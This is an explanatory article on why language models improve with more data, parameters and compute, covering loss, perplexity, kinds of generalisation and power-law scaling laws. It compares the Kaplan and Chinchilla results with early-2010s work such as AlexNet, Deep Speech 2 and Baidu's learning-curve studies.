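# Why more training data and compute made language models generalise better, and how this compares with deep learning in the early 2010s

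## What loss, generalisation and scale mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the opening of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers until the pieces that actually follow get higher probabilities. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that these predictions improve smoothly and predictably as the network, the body of training text and the amount of computation grow. Predictions also improve on text the network never trained on, and the network gets better at tasks it was not specifically trained to do, such as answering exam questions. Researchers only partly understand why. The image and speech networks of about 2010 to 2015 also improved with more data, but they mostly learned from examples that people had labelled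 for a single task, and it is not obvious how much of the explanation for their improvement applies to language models.

### Next-token prediction

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Their corpus of web pages that Reddit users had linked to held 16.2 billion words, which the tokenizer turned into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

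The parameters (N) are the adjustable numbers in the network. At each training step, the network predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text, and an algorithm works out which small change to each parameter would have raised the probability of the correct tokens. It then makes all those changes at once and moves on to the next batch. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct tokens. In Kaplan and colleagues' standard run, a batch held about half a million tokens and training took 250,000 steps.

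An epoch is one full pass over the training data. Large corpora mix several sources, and developers often draw on them unevenly, so the number of epochs in a single run can differ by source. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered only 13% of the available GitHub code. The number of training tokens (D) for this run is 1.4 trillion, because D counts every token the model processes, including repeats, rather than only unique tokens.

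All of this is pretraining, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor on a very large corpus. He regards most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the result, which is called a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further on example answers and use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that pass some check. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says roughly that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

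### Loss and perplexity

A language model's loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token in a text, based on the tokens before it. In Raschka's example, "I really like chocolate", the model uses the first three words to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the probability it gives to "chocolate" is the one used in the loss.

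Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, and their average, the loss, is 1.386. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.386 = 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If it had given the third token a probability of 1/1000 instead of 1/8, the loss would be 3.0 and the perplexity 20, because one very low probability can outweigh several higher ones in the average.

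The same numbers illustrate Pachocki's equivalence between predicting and compressing. With base-2 logarithms, the three tokens have losses of 1, 2 and 3 bits. The total, 6 bits, is the length to which an ideal compression program could shrink the text using this model's probabilities, so a model that predicted the text better would allow a shorter file.

A loss figure means little unless we know which text and tokenizer were used to measure it. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves fewer but harder predictions, which raises the loss per token even if the model is no worse. Researchers who compare models with different tokenizers therefore often divide the total loss in bits by the number of bytes in the text. The result still depends on the kind of text. In Hoffmann and colleagues' tests, Chinchilla's loss was 0.337 bits per byte on GitHub code and 1.026 on chat logs from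 a Linux support channel, a threefold difference that reflects the text more than the model.

### Three senses of generalisation

"Generalisation" can mean that a model predicts new text of the same kind as its training text. To measure this, researchers hold some text out of training and compute the loss on it, which is called the test loss. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens of their web corpus for this.

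Generalisation can also mean that performance holds up under distribution shift, a systematic difference between the test data and the training data. Kaplan and colleagues trained models only on their web corpus, then tested them on books, Wikipedia and a broader crawl of the web. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected to the usual assumption that perplexity on one distribution carries over to others, and built a benchmark of 546 domains of English and code, from individual Reddit forums to programming languages. It is sometimes unclear whether a test set counts as shifted data or ordinary held-out text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, discuss measurements of 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed set of held-out code from the company's own codebase. The models had not trained on that code, but one company's private code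 is not a random sample of a training corpus.

Finally, people say that a model generalises when it succeeds at tasks other than its training objective. Chinchilla was pretrained only to predict the next token, yet it averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Its 1.4 trillion training tokens may still have included text resembling exam questions.

The review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) divides generalisation more finely, into six main types, with separate entries for new domains, new languages and new tasks. For the effects of scale, the three above are the important ones to distinguish, because evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. For example, a model could lower its loss by getting better at predicting punctuation in web forums without getting better at arithmetic. The three do tend to change together, however.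 Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, relate a model's perplexity to its average error over a set of tasks with a simple formula.

### A small gap is not a low loss

The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss. A wide gap indicates overfitting, which means the network has fitted chance patterns in its training data that do not recur elsewhere. The gap is the wrong measure of how well a language model generalises.

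A model that ignores its input and gives each of 50,257 tokens the same probability has a loss of 10.8 on both training and test text. The gap between the two losses is exactly zero because the model has learned nothing. At the other extreme, a program that stored its training text word for word and gave almost no probability to anything else would have a training loss near zero and a very high test loss.

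In real pretraining runs, the gap between training loss and test loss is often close to zero. If a run never repeats text, the model makes its predictions on each batch before it has trained on it, so the training loss measures performance on unseen text. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore use the smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of the test loss. Kaplan and colleagues did repeat text (their standard run amounts to nearly six epochs), but saw no overfitting except in their largest models. Their small models still predicted text poorly. The curve they fitted gives a loss of about 4.0 for a model with a million parameters and 2.4 for one with a billion, which are perplexities of about 55 and 11. Neither model has much of a gap, but the larger one has a lower loss on both training and test text, and that is most of what "generalising better" means in this setting.

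### Where the test loss comes from

If the gap does not account for a high test loss, something else must. Hoffmann and colleagues' appendix supplies the pieces for an exact answer. Write L(f) for the expected loss of a predictor f on new text, and consider four predictors:

- f*, the best possible predictor, with no limit on its size or training;
- f_N, the best predictor that a network with N parameters could be;
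- f_fit, the network of that size that fits the available training data most closely;
- f_end, the network that training actually delivers.

Then

L(f_end) = L(f*) + [L(f_N) − L(f*)] + [L(f_fit) − L(f_N)] + [L(f_end) − L(f_fit)].

Everything on the right except L(f_end) cancels, so the equation always holds. The terms are, in order, the irreducible loss and the errors from too small a model, too little data, and stopping training before the fit is complete.

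The irreducible loss exists because text is partly unpredictable. After "My sister's name is", no amount of training can make the next word certain. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) points out that this loss depends on how much of the preceding text the predictor can use. The sister may have been named two pages earlier, for example. Researchers can't observe the irreducible loss directly, so they estimate it by extrapolation. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) puts it at about 0.593 bits per byte for one set of test conditions, where the best model measured, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. If this estimate is right, only about 7% of that model's loss was still removable. But the estimate is uncertain, and a modest error in it would change that percentage a great deal.

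A bigger network can come closer to the ideal predictor, but it can also fit more chance patterns in the data, so on a fixed dataset the error from too little data goes up, as *The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models* (2021) sets out. More data reduces this error. The stopping term can be negative, because a large network that fits a small dataset as closely as it can will do badly on new text, and stopping sooner helps. Kaplan and colleagues used this in their limited-data experiments, halting each run once the test loss stopped falling.

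In practice the last two terms are hard to separate, since a run that makes about one pass over the data never gets near f_fit. Hoffmann and colleagues merge them and fit a three-part formula, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the results of more than 400 training runs. For a model with 1 billion parameters (N) and 20 billion training tokens (D), their fitted values give a total loss of 2.58, of which 1.69 is irreducible, about 0.35 comes from limited size and about 0.54 from limited data and training. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) notes that when one reducible part of this formula is much larger than the other, using more compute to reduce the smaller one barely lowers the loss.

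To account for repeated text, *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit overfitting term that grows with model size and the number of epochs. The term is zero at a single epoch, which fits the near-zero gaps above.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

"Scale" covers three quantities: parameters N, training tokens D and compute C, the number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOP. Choosing any two more or less fixes the third, through the estimate

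C = 6ND.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters requires a backward pass through the network, which takes about twice as many operations, adding 4 more. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

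The estimate leaves out attention, the operations by which the network compares tokens with one another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, ignores these operations because they typically take less than 10% of the total for the models it covers. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the estimate against a fuller count for six models and found ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. For networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, N in this formula must count only the parameters used.

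Compute alone does not determine how good a model is. Chinchilla and an earlier model, Gopher, were trained with about the same amount of compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens. Chinchilla had lower loss on every part of a large test collection for which both models had scores.

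### The arithmetic of power laws

The formulas that researchers fit to these measurements, known as scaling laws, are mostly power laws of the form

L = L_inf + a·x^(−α).

Here x is the resource (parameters, tokens or compute), L_inf is the loss that would remain however large x became, a is a constant, and α is the exponent. If x is compute, and model size and data grow with it, L_inf is the irreducible loss. If x is model size alone, L_inf also includes the error caused by limited data. The reducible loss, a·x^(−α), is the part that increasing x can remove.

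Multiply x by ten and the reducible loss shrinks by a factor of 10^(−α), wherever one starts. With α = 0.05, close to what Kaplan and colleagues found for compute, that factor is 0.891, so a tenfold increase removes 11% of the reducible loss. Halving it takes an increase by a factor of 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million. Small changes in the exponent matter enormously:

| Exponent α | Reducible loss removed by a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the reducible loss |
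|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |
| 0.1 | 21% | about 1,000 times |
| 0.3 | 50% | about 10 times |

Each tenfold increase in scale removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so the absolute reduction gets smaller each time. With α = 0.05 and a starting reducible loss of 1, the first increase removes 0.109 and the sixth removes 0.061. Gains shrink this way while a power law holds, so they are not a sign that it has broken down.

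A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, which is how Weng (2026) introduces the subject in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. If the loss has a floor, L_inf, above zero, the line is straight only after subtracting the floor, and the choice of floor changes the exponent. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss from 2.58 to 2.48. If the floor is 1.69, the reducible loss has fallen by 11% and the exponent is about 0.05. If the floor is zero, it has fallen by 4% and the exponent is about 0.017. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves with no floor, although they noted that the true one must be above zero. Liu argues in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that omitting the floor biased the early exponents. Exponents from fits with and without a floor are therefore not comparable.

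## Deep learning in the early 2010s and what more data bought it

Around 2012, most successful neural networks learned from labelled examples, such as photographs tagged with the name of an object or recordings with a transcript. Researchers expected these networks to improve with more data but could not say by how much. By 2019 they had measured the improvement in several fields, and the curves had the same form as those for language models.

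### AlexNet

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the image classifier now called AlexNet. Its training images came from ImageNet, a collection of over 15 million pictures from the web in roughly 22,000 categories. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had labelled the pictures. An annual competition used a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 150,000 test images.

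AlexNet had 60 million parameters in eight layers. The first five layers were convolutional, meaning they slid small filters across the image and used the same parameters at every position. The last three held most of the parameters, and every neuron in them took input from every neuron in the previous layer. The network output a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. Training minimised the same loss used for language models, but the network predicted an image's category instead of the next token.

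AlexNet was too large for the memory of one graphics processor (GPU), so Krizhevsky and colleagues split it across two Nvidia GTX 580 cards with 3 GB each. Training took five to six days, for about 90 passes through the training data. AlexNet's artificial neurons output zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise. Training would have taken much longer with the usual kind, whose output levels off for large inputs. In a test on a smaller network, switching from the usual kind to AlexNet's kind made training six times faster.

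The competition scored entries by top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among the five the classifier rated most probable.

| Entry in the 2012 competition | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Runner-up, several classifiers built on hand-designed image features | 26.2% |
| One AlexNet | 18.2% |
| One AlexNet with an extra layer, trained first on all 15 million images | 16.6% |
| Five AlexNets, averaged | 16.4% |
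| Seven networks, averaged, two of them trained first on all 15 million images | 15.3% |

The winning error of 15.3% therefore came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, though a single one would still have won by 8 percentage points. The third row is the closest the paper comes to measuring the effect of more data. Training first on about twelve times as many images was associated with a 9% lower error, but the extra layer may account for some of that. The evidence on network size is also only suggestive. The two-GPU network's top-5 error was 1.2 points lower than that of a version with half as many filters in each convolutional layer. Krizhevsky and colleagues concluded that their results would improve if they simply waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

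### Why AlexNet needed dropout and data augmentation

AlexNet had 50 parameters for every training image. Krizhevsky and colleagues explained the risk of overfitting by counting bits. Picking one category out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit per parameter. With so little constraint, many combinations of parameter values can fit the training labels, including some that rely on accidental details of particular photographs. Ninety passes over the same images give training plenty of opportunity to find those combinations. Chinchilla, by comparison, had 20 training tokens for every parameter, and most of the text in its dataset was used about once or not at all.

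One remedy was data augmentation, making altered copies of the training images that keep the same label. Krizhevsky and colleagues scaled every image to 256 by 256 pixels, then trained on random patches of 224 by 224 pixels and their mirror images. By their count, this gave 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of each image. The versions overlap heavily, so they help much less than 2,048 new photographs would, but they stop the network from recognising a training image by the exact position of its pixels. Without augmentation, the network overfitted so badly that the researchers would have had to use a much smaller one.

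They also changed the colours. They found the main ways pixel colours varied across the training set, and each time the network trained on an image, they added a random amount of each variation to all of its pixels. This imitates a change in the brightness or colour of the light, which does not alter what the object is. It lowered top-1 error, the share of images for which the classifier's first choice is wrong, by more than one percentage point. The CPU prepared the altered images while the GPUs trained on the previous batch, so augmentation added almost no training time.

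Dropout works on the network instead of the data. Each time the network trains on an image, every neuron in the first two fully connected layers has a 50% chance of being switched off, which means it outputs zero and takes no part in the update. Each of those layers has 4,096 neurons, so there are 2^8192 possible combinations, and practically every image trains a different sub-network, though all the sub-networks share the same parameters. Because any other neuron may be off, each one has to learn a feature that is useful in many combinations.

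At test time all the neurons are on, and the network multiplies their outputs by 0.5. If four neurons each output 1, the next layer receives 2 on average during training, and 4 × 0.5 = 2 at test time. Krizhevsky and colleagues describe this as a reasonable approximation to taking the geometric mean of the predictions of all the sub-networks. Training separate networks and averaging their predictions would have multiplied the training compute, whereas dropout only doubled the number of steps. AlexNet overfitted substantially without dropout.

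They also used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Weight decay is usually used to limit overfitting, but here it also lowered the error on the training images, so it must have been helping the network learn in some other way. The bit-counting argument has limits too. Later experiments, in which networks memorised random labels, showed that the number of parameters does not determine how well a network generalises.

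### Learning from text before 2012

Researchers working on text had already seen simple methods improve steadily with more data. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) studied words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". They hid these words and had a program choose the right one from the surrounding text. Well-edited text already contains the right answer, so nobody had to label examples by hand, as is also true of next-token prediction. Earlier work on this problem had used training corpora of at most about a million words. Banko and Brill collected a billion words and tested on Wall Street Journal articles, which they had excluded from the training text.

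For the four learning methods compared, average accuracy rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the corpus size, and was still rising at a billion words. Between a million words and a billion, the error rate in choosing between "then" and "than" fell from 3.8% to 1.2%, and for "among" and "between" it fell from 18.2% to 9.8%. If error followed a power law in corpus size, the exponents would be about 0.16 and 0.09, but two points per curve can't show that it did.

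Banko and Brill also tried training on machine-labelled text. They trained ten classifiers on a million correctly labelled words, ran them on the rest of the corpus, and added the cases on which all ten agreed to the training data. Accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to a peak of 97.2% with 100 million words, then fell to 95.9% with 500 million. With the full billion words and correct labels, which the text itself supplies for this task, accuracy reached 98.8%.

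In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) built language models for translation systems from up to 2 trillion tokens, more than Chinchilla processed fifteen years later. These were n-gram models, essentially tables of how often each short sequence of tokens occurs. To score "chocolate" after "I really like", such a model divides the count of "I really like chocolate" by the count of "I really like". If the longer sequence never occurred, the model uses the score for "really like chocolate" instead and applies a constant penalty to it (Brants, Dean and colleagues, 2008, patent application). Brants and colleagues named this crude rule Stupid Backoff, and found that it came close to a more careful standard method as the data grew.

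Their largest tables held 300 billion sequences, so neither the amount of text nor the number of stored values was small even by later standards. The tables were limited because they had no way to represent that two phrases are similar, so a count for "I really like chocolate" didn't help with "I truly love chocolate". More text fills in more entries, but each entry is useful only when its own words come up again. A neural network adjusts shared parameters on every example, so what it learns from one phrase can affect its predictions for another.

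In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) argued that researchers should accept the complexity of language and learn from the noisy, unlabelled data that people produce anyway. They observed that physics has short formulas, while an incomplete grammar of English runs to over 1,700 pages. Because unlabelled data is much more plentiful than labelled data, they advised choosing representations that allow learning without labels. They thought a trillion-word corpus might contain a complete model for certain tasks, if someone knew how to extract it.

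By 2012, the belief that more data and larger networks help was well established and well supported. Training without human labels also had advocates, but no one had yet trained a large neural network on unlabelled text at close to the scale of Brants and colleagues' tables. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected unsupervised pretraining to help, especially if computing power grew faster than the supply of labelled images, but they left it out to keep their experiments simple. They hoped eventually to train on video. No one had a formula that predicted the gain from scaling up. Theory predicted power laws with exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the exponents researchers measured in real networks were much smaller.

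### Learning curves for speech and images

A learning curve here shows how the test error of a kind of network falls as its training set grows. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) includes one for a speech recognition system, built at the Chinese company Baidu, that turned audio directly into letters. The researchers trained a network with 68 million parameters on random subsets of a dataset containing about 12,000 hours of transcribed English. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

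| Hours of training audio | Word error, ordinary speech | Word error, noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 20.4% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

Amodei and colleagues described this as a power law in which a tenfold increase in data lowers the error by about 40%. The results fit a power law only roughly, because the curve flattens on logarithmic axes. On ordinary speech, the first tenfold increase removed 53% of the error and the second removed 39% of what remained. This may be because the network's size was fixed, and a network with limited capacity gains less from extra audio. In separate runs, a network with 100 million parameters had a word error rate of 7.8%, compared with 10.6% for one of the same type with 18 million.

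The data took a lot of work to prepare. The raw transcripts for 3,600 of the English hours were unreliable, so the team built a pipeline to match them to the audio and discard bad matches. This reduced the word error rate in the transcripts from 17% to 5% but discarded almost half of the examples. The team also added background noise to 40% of the recordings, much as Krizhevsky and colleagues had altered their images. The team suspected that the variety of speakers, microphones and settings mattered as much as the number of hours, but lacked the labels to test this.

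One training run took a few times 10^19 operations. Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 by the 6ND estimate, roughly ten thousand times as much.

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues pointed out in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) that image-recognition researchers still trained on the same million or so ImageNet images, even though networks and GPUs had become much more powerful since AlexNet. They blamed this mainly on the lack of larger datasets with labels that people had checked. They instead used JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million images. An algorithm had labelled the images using web text, links and user feedback, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. For example, it might label a picture of tortoiseshell glasses "tortoise".

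Sun and colleagues trained a 101-layer network on these images for two months on 50 GPUs, enough for only four passes through them. They then trained it further on standard tasks and compared it with the same network trained first on ImageNet. On a benchmark for locating objects in photographs, the network trained first on the larger set scored 36.7 out of 100, compared with 34.3 for the one trained first on ImageNet. On ImageNet classification, the extra images raised top-1 accuracy from 77.5% to 79.2%. Some test images, including 5,536 of the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set, had near-duplicates among the 300 million, but removing those test images hardly changed the results.

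Sun and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from the number of images or the variety of labels. With 30 million images, the object-location score was 31.2 when the labels covered about 1,000 categories and 31.9 when they covered all 18,291. The gain therefore came mostly from having more images. Larger networks benefited more: the 300 million images added about 1.9 points for a 50-layer network and 3 points for a 152-layer one. They thought performance in an earlier study might have levelled off at 100 million images because that study used smaller, older networks.

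When they varied the amount of data from 10 million to 300 million images, performance rose with its logarithm. That sounds different from a power law. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, while on a power law it removes the same fraction of the remaining error. Over a limited range, however, the two are hard to tell apart, because

x^(−α) = e^(−α ln x) ≈ 1 − α ln x

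when α ln x is small. With an exponent of 0.05 and 30 times as much data, the power law leaves 84% of the error and the logarithmic approximation leaves 83%. The two would separate over a wider range, and a logarithmic curve can't continue forever, because accuracy would eventually pass 100%.

Later work on images supported the main findings. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports the same logarithmic growth in a 2018 study that used Instagram photographs and hashtags, and says that network size limited the gains in all the studies it reviewed. Google later expanded its collection to nearly 3 billion images. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) found that training on the larger collection gave a better model even before it had seen as many images as the smaller collection contained. Training on the smaller collection would not have repeated any images by that point, so reduced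 overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

### Power laws in four fields

The broadest set of measurements from this period came from Baidu, where Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used roughly 50 years of GPU time to measure learning curves in four fields:

- For machine translation, they trained a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one token at a time, on 4.5 million pairs of German and English sentences.
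- For language modelling, they trained two kinds of recurrent network to predict the next word or the next character in a corpus of about a billion words.
- For image classification, they trained networks of 10 to 200 layers on between 1 and 800 ImageNet pictures per category.
- For speech recognition, they trained Deep Speech 2 and a newer design on the Deep Speech 2 recordings.

In each field, the researchers cut the training data into random subsets, each about twice the size of the last. For each subset, they searched for the network size and settings that gave the lowest error on a fixed validation set. They mostly removed regularisation, to see how large a network had to be to overfit a given amount of data. Then they plotted the error of the best network against the size of the subset.

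The results were close to power laws in all four fields. The exponents below are written so that a larger number means a faster fall.

| Task and measure | Exponent | Error or loss removed by ten times the data | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words, loss | 0.066–0.070 | 14–15% | 20,000–36,000 times |
| Predicting characters, loss | 0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Translation, error per token | 0.128 | 26% | 220 times |
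| Speech, error per character | 0.296–0.299 | 49–50% | 10 times |
| Images, top-1 error | 0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
| Images, loss | 0.350 | 55% | 7 times |

The exponent depends partly on the measure used. For the same image networks, top-5 error had an exponent of 0.488, above the overall range of about 0.07 to 0.35 that Hestness and colleagues give.

These curves have no floor, so the caution about the early language-model exponents applies here too. The missing floor probably matters more for text than for images, because a photograph usually contains enough information to determine its label, while several words could often come next in a sentence. Some of the difference between the exponents, 0.07 for words and 0.35 for images, may therefore come from how predictable the data are rather than how quickly networks learn from them.

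All the exponents were below the 0.5 that theory suggested. Hestness and colleagues illustrated the theoretical value with a program that estimates the bias of a coin by counting heads. Its expected error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tosses, so ten times as many tosses cut the error by 68%. Hestness and colleagues had no explanation for why the error of real networks falls so much more slowly as data grows.

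Hestness and colleagues also found no way to make the curves steeper. The two kinds of word-predicting network had almost equal exponents despite considerable differences in design. Doubling the number of layers in one of them, from two to four, made it about 1.5% worse at every data size but left the slope unchanged. A different training algorithm lowered the curve for character prediction by about 5% but hardly affected its slope. They concluded that better designs shift the curve without changing the exponent. For text, however, they had tested only recurrent networks, not the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

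The best network size also grew with the data, but more slowly. For ten times as much text, the best word-predicting networks had about five times as many parameters, and for ten times as many images, the best classifiers had just under four times as many. These sizes gave the lowest error for a given amount of data, regardless of compute, so they are not the compute-optimal sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues looked for.

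Hestness and colleagues divide a learning curve into three regions. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing. Their image classifiers stayed in this region until they had about 25 pictures per category, with a loss near 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is the loss from guessing evenly among 1,000 categories. In the power-law region, each new example helps the network predict others. In the irreducible error region, more data no longer helps, because the answer is uncertain or some of the labels are wrong. They reached this last region only in toy problems and predicted that it would also appear in real tasks.

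Some curves did bend upwards at the largest data sizes, which Hestness and colleagues attributed to networks of fixed size running out of capacity and to larger networks being harder to train. Their speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. When the word-predicting networks drifted above the line, the team adjusted the batch size and other settings until the results were on the trend or just above it. The straight lines therefore depend on a good deal of tuning, and someone who simply added data to an existing setup could expect to do worse.

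If the power laws hold, they can also be used to estimate how much data a model would need to reach a given error rate. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) extended the curves to the error rates a useful product might need, and found that language tasks would require the largest increases in data because their exponents are low.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

To use these curves, a developer still had to know how large a network to train, which Hestness and colleagues had found by searching at every scale. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) looked for a formula that would give the error for any combination of network size and amount of data. They trained networks on six image and three text datasets, varying both quantities and keeping all other settings fixed. Increasing either quantity alone reduced the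 error, but only to a limit set by the other.

In the notation for parameters (N) and training data (D), their formula begins with the sum

e = c + A/N^α + B/D^β.

This has the same three parts as the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models three years later. Rosenfeld and colleagues added a correction for the region where networks only guess:

error = ε₀ · e / √(e² + η²).

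Here ε₀ is the error of random guessing, and η is a fitted constant that sets where the network begins to do better than guessing. If the network or the dataset is tiny, e is much larger than η and the fraction is close to 1, so the error is close to that of guessing. As both grow, e becomes small compared with η, and the error falls in proportion to e until only the floor, c, remains. They acknowledge that they chose this correction for convenience, and other functions might work as well.

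The formula has at most six adjustable constants, and for each dataset they fitted it to between 42 and 49 combinations of network size and amount of data. For ImageNet and a text dataset drawn from Wikipedia, they also fitted it only to runs with up to one-sixteenth of the full number of parameters and up to one-eighth of the data, then used it to predict the results of the larger runs. The average relative error was under 5%. The largest language model in the study had 41 million parameters and was trained on 100 million words of text, so the result was little evidence about models a thousand times larger.

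## How language model loss depends on model size, data and compute

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published measurements like those of Rosenfeld and colleagues, but for much larger language models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind took similar measurements on even larger models. Both groups found power laws, but they disagreed about how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more text. Other researchers did not work out why until 2024.

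### Power laws for size, data and compute

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They excluded the embeddings, mainly a table that turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers, from the parameter count N. Nearly all the networks then fell on a single curve of loss against N, whereas counting the embeddings put networks with different numbers of layers on different curves.

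They measured the effect of each resource while keeping the other two plentiful. For model size, they trained each network on the whole corpus until its loss had almost stopped falling. For data, they trained one network of about 700 million parameters on subsets of the corpus, with early stopping. For compute, they looked for the lowest loss that any size of model could reach with a given budget. They then adjusted the budget for batch size, because a very large batch uses more compute than it needs to. The results fit three formulas:

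L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

In the last formula, C is in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning. The exponents give the rate of improvement:

| Resource | Exponent | Loss removed by doubling it | Loss removed by a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
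| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Data | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

These gains disappear if one resource grows while another stays fixed. Kaplan and colleagues found that the penalty for having too little data depends on N^0.74/D, so a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid it. They estimated that a model with a billion parameters needs about 23 billion tokens, roughly the size of their corpus, to keep the penalty below 0.02. That is about how much the loss varied between runs that differed only in their random starting point.

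The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

Later in 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues extended the measurements to images, video, mathematics problems and pictures paired with captions. They used the same kind of transformer, and its loss followed a power law in each case, with a constant added to the formula for the level below which loss would not fall. The best model size grew with compute at a similar rate for all these types of data.

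### Transformers and LSTMs

Kaplan and colleagues also compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the most common recurrent design. An LSTM stores information from earlier tokens in a fixed-length list of numbers, which it updates with each new token. In a transformer, attention gives every position direct access to all earlier positions in the context, the stretch of text the network can use at once. The context in their experiments was 1,024 tokens long.

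Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text with the same context length, then computed the loss at each position in the context. Near the beginning, where there is little earlier text to use, the LSTMs predicted as well as transformers with the same number of parameters. Later in the context, the LSTMs stopped benefiting from the extra text, while the transformers kept improving. Larger transformers also benefited more from additional context.

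Hestness and colleagues concluded that better designs do not make the loss curve steeper, but recurrent networks were the only kind they tested on text. Their conclusion may hold among recurrent networks and still be wrong for the change to transformers, because an LSTM still has difficulty with long context when it has more parameters.

The comparison also depends on whether models are matched by parameter count or by compute. Kaplan and colleagues tried a recurrent transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly and so uses each parameter several times per token. It did slightly better than an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters, but this reuse meant it needed more compute.

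### The advice to favour model size

Because C = 6ND, a fixed compute budget can train either a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of text. Weng regards the choice between them as the core of the subject.

Kaplan and colleagues worked out the best split from the way loss falls during a run. After S training steps, the loss was close to

L = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76,

where N_c and S_c are fitted constants. The size term stays the same however long training lasts. The training term has an exponent ten times as large, so it shrinks quickly at first and soon there is little left to remove. The cheapest way to reach a given loss is to stop when the training term has fallen to about a tenth of the size term, well before the model has learned all it can. At the time, researchers usually trained until the loss was within about 2% of its final level. To reach the same loss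 by the cheapest route, a model needs 2.7 times as many parameters but only about an eighth as many steps, and the run takes 65% less compute.

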